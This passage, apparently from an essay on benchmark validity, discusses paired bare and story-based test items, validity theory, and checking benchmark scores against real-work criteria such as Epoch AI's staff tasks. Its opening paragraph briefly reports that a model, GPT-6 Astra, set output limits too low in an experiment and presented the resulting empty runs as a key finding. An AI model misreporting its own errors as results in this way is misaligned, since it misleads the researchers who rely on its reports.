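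Much real work also involves tools and unclear goals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

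Adding a story to a bare item would not have revealed either weakness, because solving a pair involves no experiments and whether a graph is too cluttered is a matter of judgement. Pairs can only cover tasks that have a bare version with a definite answer, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. A set of pairs is therefore likely to leave out much of the work that models do worst.

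Most pairs also leave out interaction with other people, such as customers who change their minds or colleagues who have to be asked for information. AI models diagnosed far fewer cases when they had to interview the patient than when they got the full report. The Oxford Internet Institute makes the related point that medical exams cover only a small part of what doctors do. Rewriting the exam questions as stories about patients would leave the rest of the job untested.

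Finally, a pair result doesn't include the cost of a mistake, which the decision step requires. Suppose a wrong arrival time costs the firm $5, and paying a dispatcher to make a reliable estimate costs 50 cents. If the model costs almost nothing to run, it is worth using if it is wrong less than 10% of the time. A model that gets 94% of equations and 88% of van problems right would be worth using based on its bare score but not its contextual score, so the 6-point gap changes the decision. If the parcels contain medicine and a wrong time costs $50, the model has to be wrong less than 1% of the time. Both scores are then far too low, so the context effect doesn't change the decision.

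### Is setting up the problem part of the ability?

One objection to the term "surface context" is that it suggests the setting is separate from the real task. A dispatcher starts from an email, and working out which equation it implies may be the hardest part of the job. A test that treats this step as irrelevant would leave out the ability that users care about. The ContextMATH results partly support the objection, since most of the errors that its developers classified were in setting up the problem.

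Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what validity is, and Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two accounts of it. On the correspondence account, a test is valid if it stands in the right relation to the construct, for example if differences in the construct cause the differences in scores. Before interpreting a drop on the stories, anyone who takes this view has to decide whether mathematical ability includes setting up problems. On the argument-based account, validity belongs to a particular use or interpretation of the scores, so the same drop can be irrelevant for one purpose and central for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka see the accounts as compatible, with the first describing what validity is and the second how to establish it.

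A practical reply, from the argument-based account, is to define the intended use before deciding which differences between the versions are irrelevant. Suppose a model gets 92% of the equations and 80% of the stories right, and two firms are thinking of buying it. Each firm can decide which score matters without settling what mathematical ability is. At one, software takes distances and speeds from the order system and gives the model an equation, so the firm can ignore the score on stories. At the other, dispatchers paste in customers' emails, so 80% is the better guide and the 12-point gap reflects something the firm needs the model to do.

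Some common advice about benchmarks is hard to follow unless the evaluator names a use for the model. The Oxford-led review recommends controlling for factors unrelated to the concept being measured and making test items represent real-world conditions. For the van problem, the first recommendation favours the equation and the second favours the email. The review also gives the example of a logic puzzle that requires its answer in a complicated format, which makes a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong look worse than it is. That is a fair criticism of a logic test, but a wrong format is a real failure if another program has to read the answer.

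The reply works less well for claims that aren't about a particular use. Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about things one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, from claims about abstract constructs, such as mathematical reasoning. If two people disagree about whether "this model reasons mathematically" covers reading an email, they can't settle the matter by pointing to how a customer will use the model. A pair at least lets them measure how much of the score depends on the point they disagree about. Adding a version in words but without a setting, as Koedinger and Nathan did, narrows the disagreement further.

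A benchmark developer could also abuse the reply by claiming, after a model does badly on the stories, that reading was never part of the intended use. The team should therefore write down the intended use, and the differences it considers irrelevant, before it runs any models.

### What each outcome permits

Once it is clear how the score will be used, the pattern of results across models and items determines how far the bare score can substitute for the contextual score.

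| Outcome | Example | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Small uniform gap | Every model loses between 0 and 2 points. | The bare score is a good substitute for the contextual score on this kind of task. |
| Large uniform gap | Every model loses about 1 logit, such as from 90% to 77%. | Bare scores still put the models in the right order, but they overstate how often each succeeds in this setting. |
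| Gap varying by item | Models lose nothing on stories about speed and 20 points on stories about fuel. | The average gap applies only to a similar mix of items. A buyer should look at the items closest to their own work. |
| Changed ranking | The best model on equations comes third on stories. | The two versions measure partly different abilities, so measurement invariance fails. A buyer whose work resembles the stories should choose by the contextual score. |
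| Both versions at the ceiling | Every model solves 99% or 100% of both. | The items are too easy to show whether the setting matters. The team needs harder ones. |

These conclusions hold only for the tasks, settings and range of models in the study, and only if the team has enough data to rule out chance.

A model that solves all 200 items in both versions could still fail up to about 1.5% of similar items, which is more than the firm delivering medicine could accept.

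None of the five outcomes shows how well the model will perform in real use. Someone has to compare the scores with a criterion to find that out.

### Why agreement between benchmarks is not enough

Another benchmark is a weak criterion, even though its scores already exist, because two benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to the abilities they are named after. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, a multiple-choice test of refusal was grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-response tests of refusal. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark also agreed more than rankings for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks.

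One of their examples is BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. It includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Pairing the question with an isomorphic version about X and Y could help distinguish bias from poor reasoning, because the change removes the stereotype and keeps the logic. A model that goes wrong only with the names is more likely to be biased than bad at reasoning.

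The same problem can affect a study of pairs, where scores on the contextual items and the real work may agree because the same language model marked both. Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks that need human graders or more than one turn, mostly for practical reasons. Even strong agreement among the remaining benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence about long or interactive work.

### High index scores and real tasks

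Models at the top of a benchmark index can still fall short on real tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

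A single index can also hide differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index for two earlier models:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering index | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's work tasks (October 2026) | 65% | 65% |

Someone choosing a model for programming might therefore do better with the software index than with the overall one. But a more specific benchmark would not always help, since Fable 5.1 led in software and still did not have a higher average on Epoch's tasks. The October round covered only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so equal averages don't show that the two models are equally good at the work. If the difference between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence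 interval for the average difference would run from about −13 to 13 points.

How much a model's shortfall matters depends on how its work will be used. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. A manager can't hand whole tasks to such a model without checking the results, but may still find it helpful for producing drafts that they plan to correct anyway.

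Epoch's tasks differ from the benchmark items in length, tools, marking and much else, so they aren't contextual versions of those items. The results are therefore evidence that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but not evidence that realistic settings caused the failures. They also don't show whether a set of contextual items would have predicted those failures.

### Testing the scores against a criterion

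Adding stories to the items makes more work for the item writers, and it helps a buyer only if the contextual score predicts field results better than the bare score does. The large pair studies, such as ContextMATH and *RealSWE*, did not compare their scores with field results.

Here is how the delivery firm could run such a study. It gives 30 models the same 500 pairs. Over the next month, each model also estimates the arrival times for the same 1,000 real deliveries, working from the messages and records that dispatchers use. The firm stores these estimates without sending them to customers. An estimate counts as right if the van arrives within 15 minutes of it, so nobody has to judge the answers. The firm then fits a regression across the 30 models:

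field success = a + b × bare score + c × contextual score

Suppose that field success correlates at 0.60 with the bare score and 0.75 with the contextual score, and that the two scores correlate at 0.80 with each other. The bare score alone explains 0.60² = 36% of the variation in field success. The two scores together explain:

(0.60² + 0.75² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.56

The contextual score alone explains just as much (0.75² = 0.56), so in this example the bare score adds nothing once the firm knows the contextual one. With the same correlations, the improvement from 36% to 56% would be statistically significant for 30 independent models (p < 0.01) but not for 10 (p = 0.11).

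Even a clear improvement in prediction may be small in practice. If models' field success has a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical error in predicting it falls from 6.4 points with the bare score alone to 5.3 with both scores. The firm would have to decide whether that reduction is worth the cost of writing 500 stories.

Three further comparisons would make the result more convincing:

- The firm should also run a second set of 500 bare items. More items of any kind make a score more precise, so the stories should improve the prediction by more than extra equations do.
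- It should add a general index of model ability to the regression. Desai and colleagues note that one general ability may drive performance on many benchmarks. If the 30 models range from very weak to very strong, almost any test will predict field success.
- It should check the predictions on families of models that it left out when fitting the regression.

Existing data could reduce the testing needed for the benchmark half, though field results are much harder to obtain. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Researchers could select bare items from it, write contextual partners and run only the partners, provided the same models are still available under the same conditions.

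### Choosing the criterion

A study like this is only as good as its criterion. As the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, if we already had a perfect measure of reasoning ability, we wouldn't need the benchmark. The delivery firm avoids this problem because it wants to predict arrival times, which it can record. A researcher who wants to predict "usefulness at work" has to choose a substitute measure, and the available ones have weaknesses.

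The Remote Labor Index is one candidate criterion for performance in real use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, it gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people judge each result against a paid professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. A criterion that nearly every model fails can't show which benchmark score predicts success, just as a test at the ceiling can't show a context effect. By July 2026, three newer models had reached 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%, which gives a study more variation to compare with benchmark scores.

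Even results on realistic tasks are not results from real use. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that experts designed to resemble real work in many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained limited, and treats this as a sign that the benchmark misses something. That may be true, but firms can also be slow to adopt a tool that works, so limited economic effects are weak evidence about what the models can do.

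A criterion can also change while researchers are using it. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Repeatedly removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but a model's average can then stay the same while the model takes over more of the actual work. A study that compares pair scores with such a test should use one fixed set of tasks for all the models.

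A firm that uses only one model can't run a regression across 30 models, but it can compare types of task. It might sort its enquiries into 40 types, write several pairs for each, and check whether the contextual scores are better than the bare scores at predicting where the model goes wrong in the field. The result would not show which model to buy, but dispatchers could use it to decide which estimates to check by hand.
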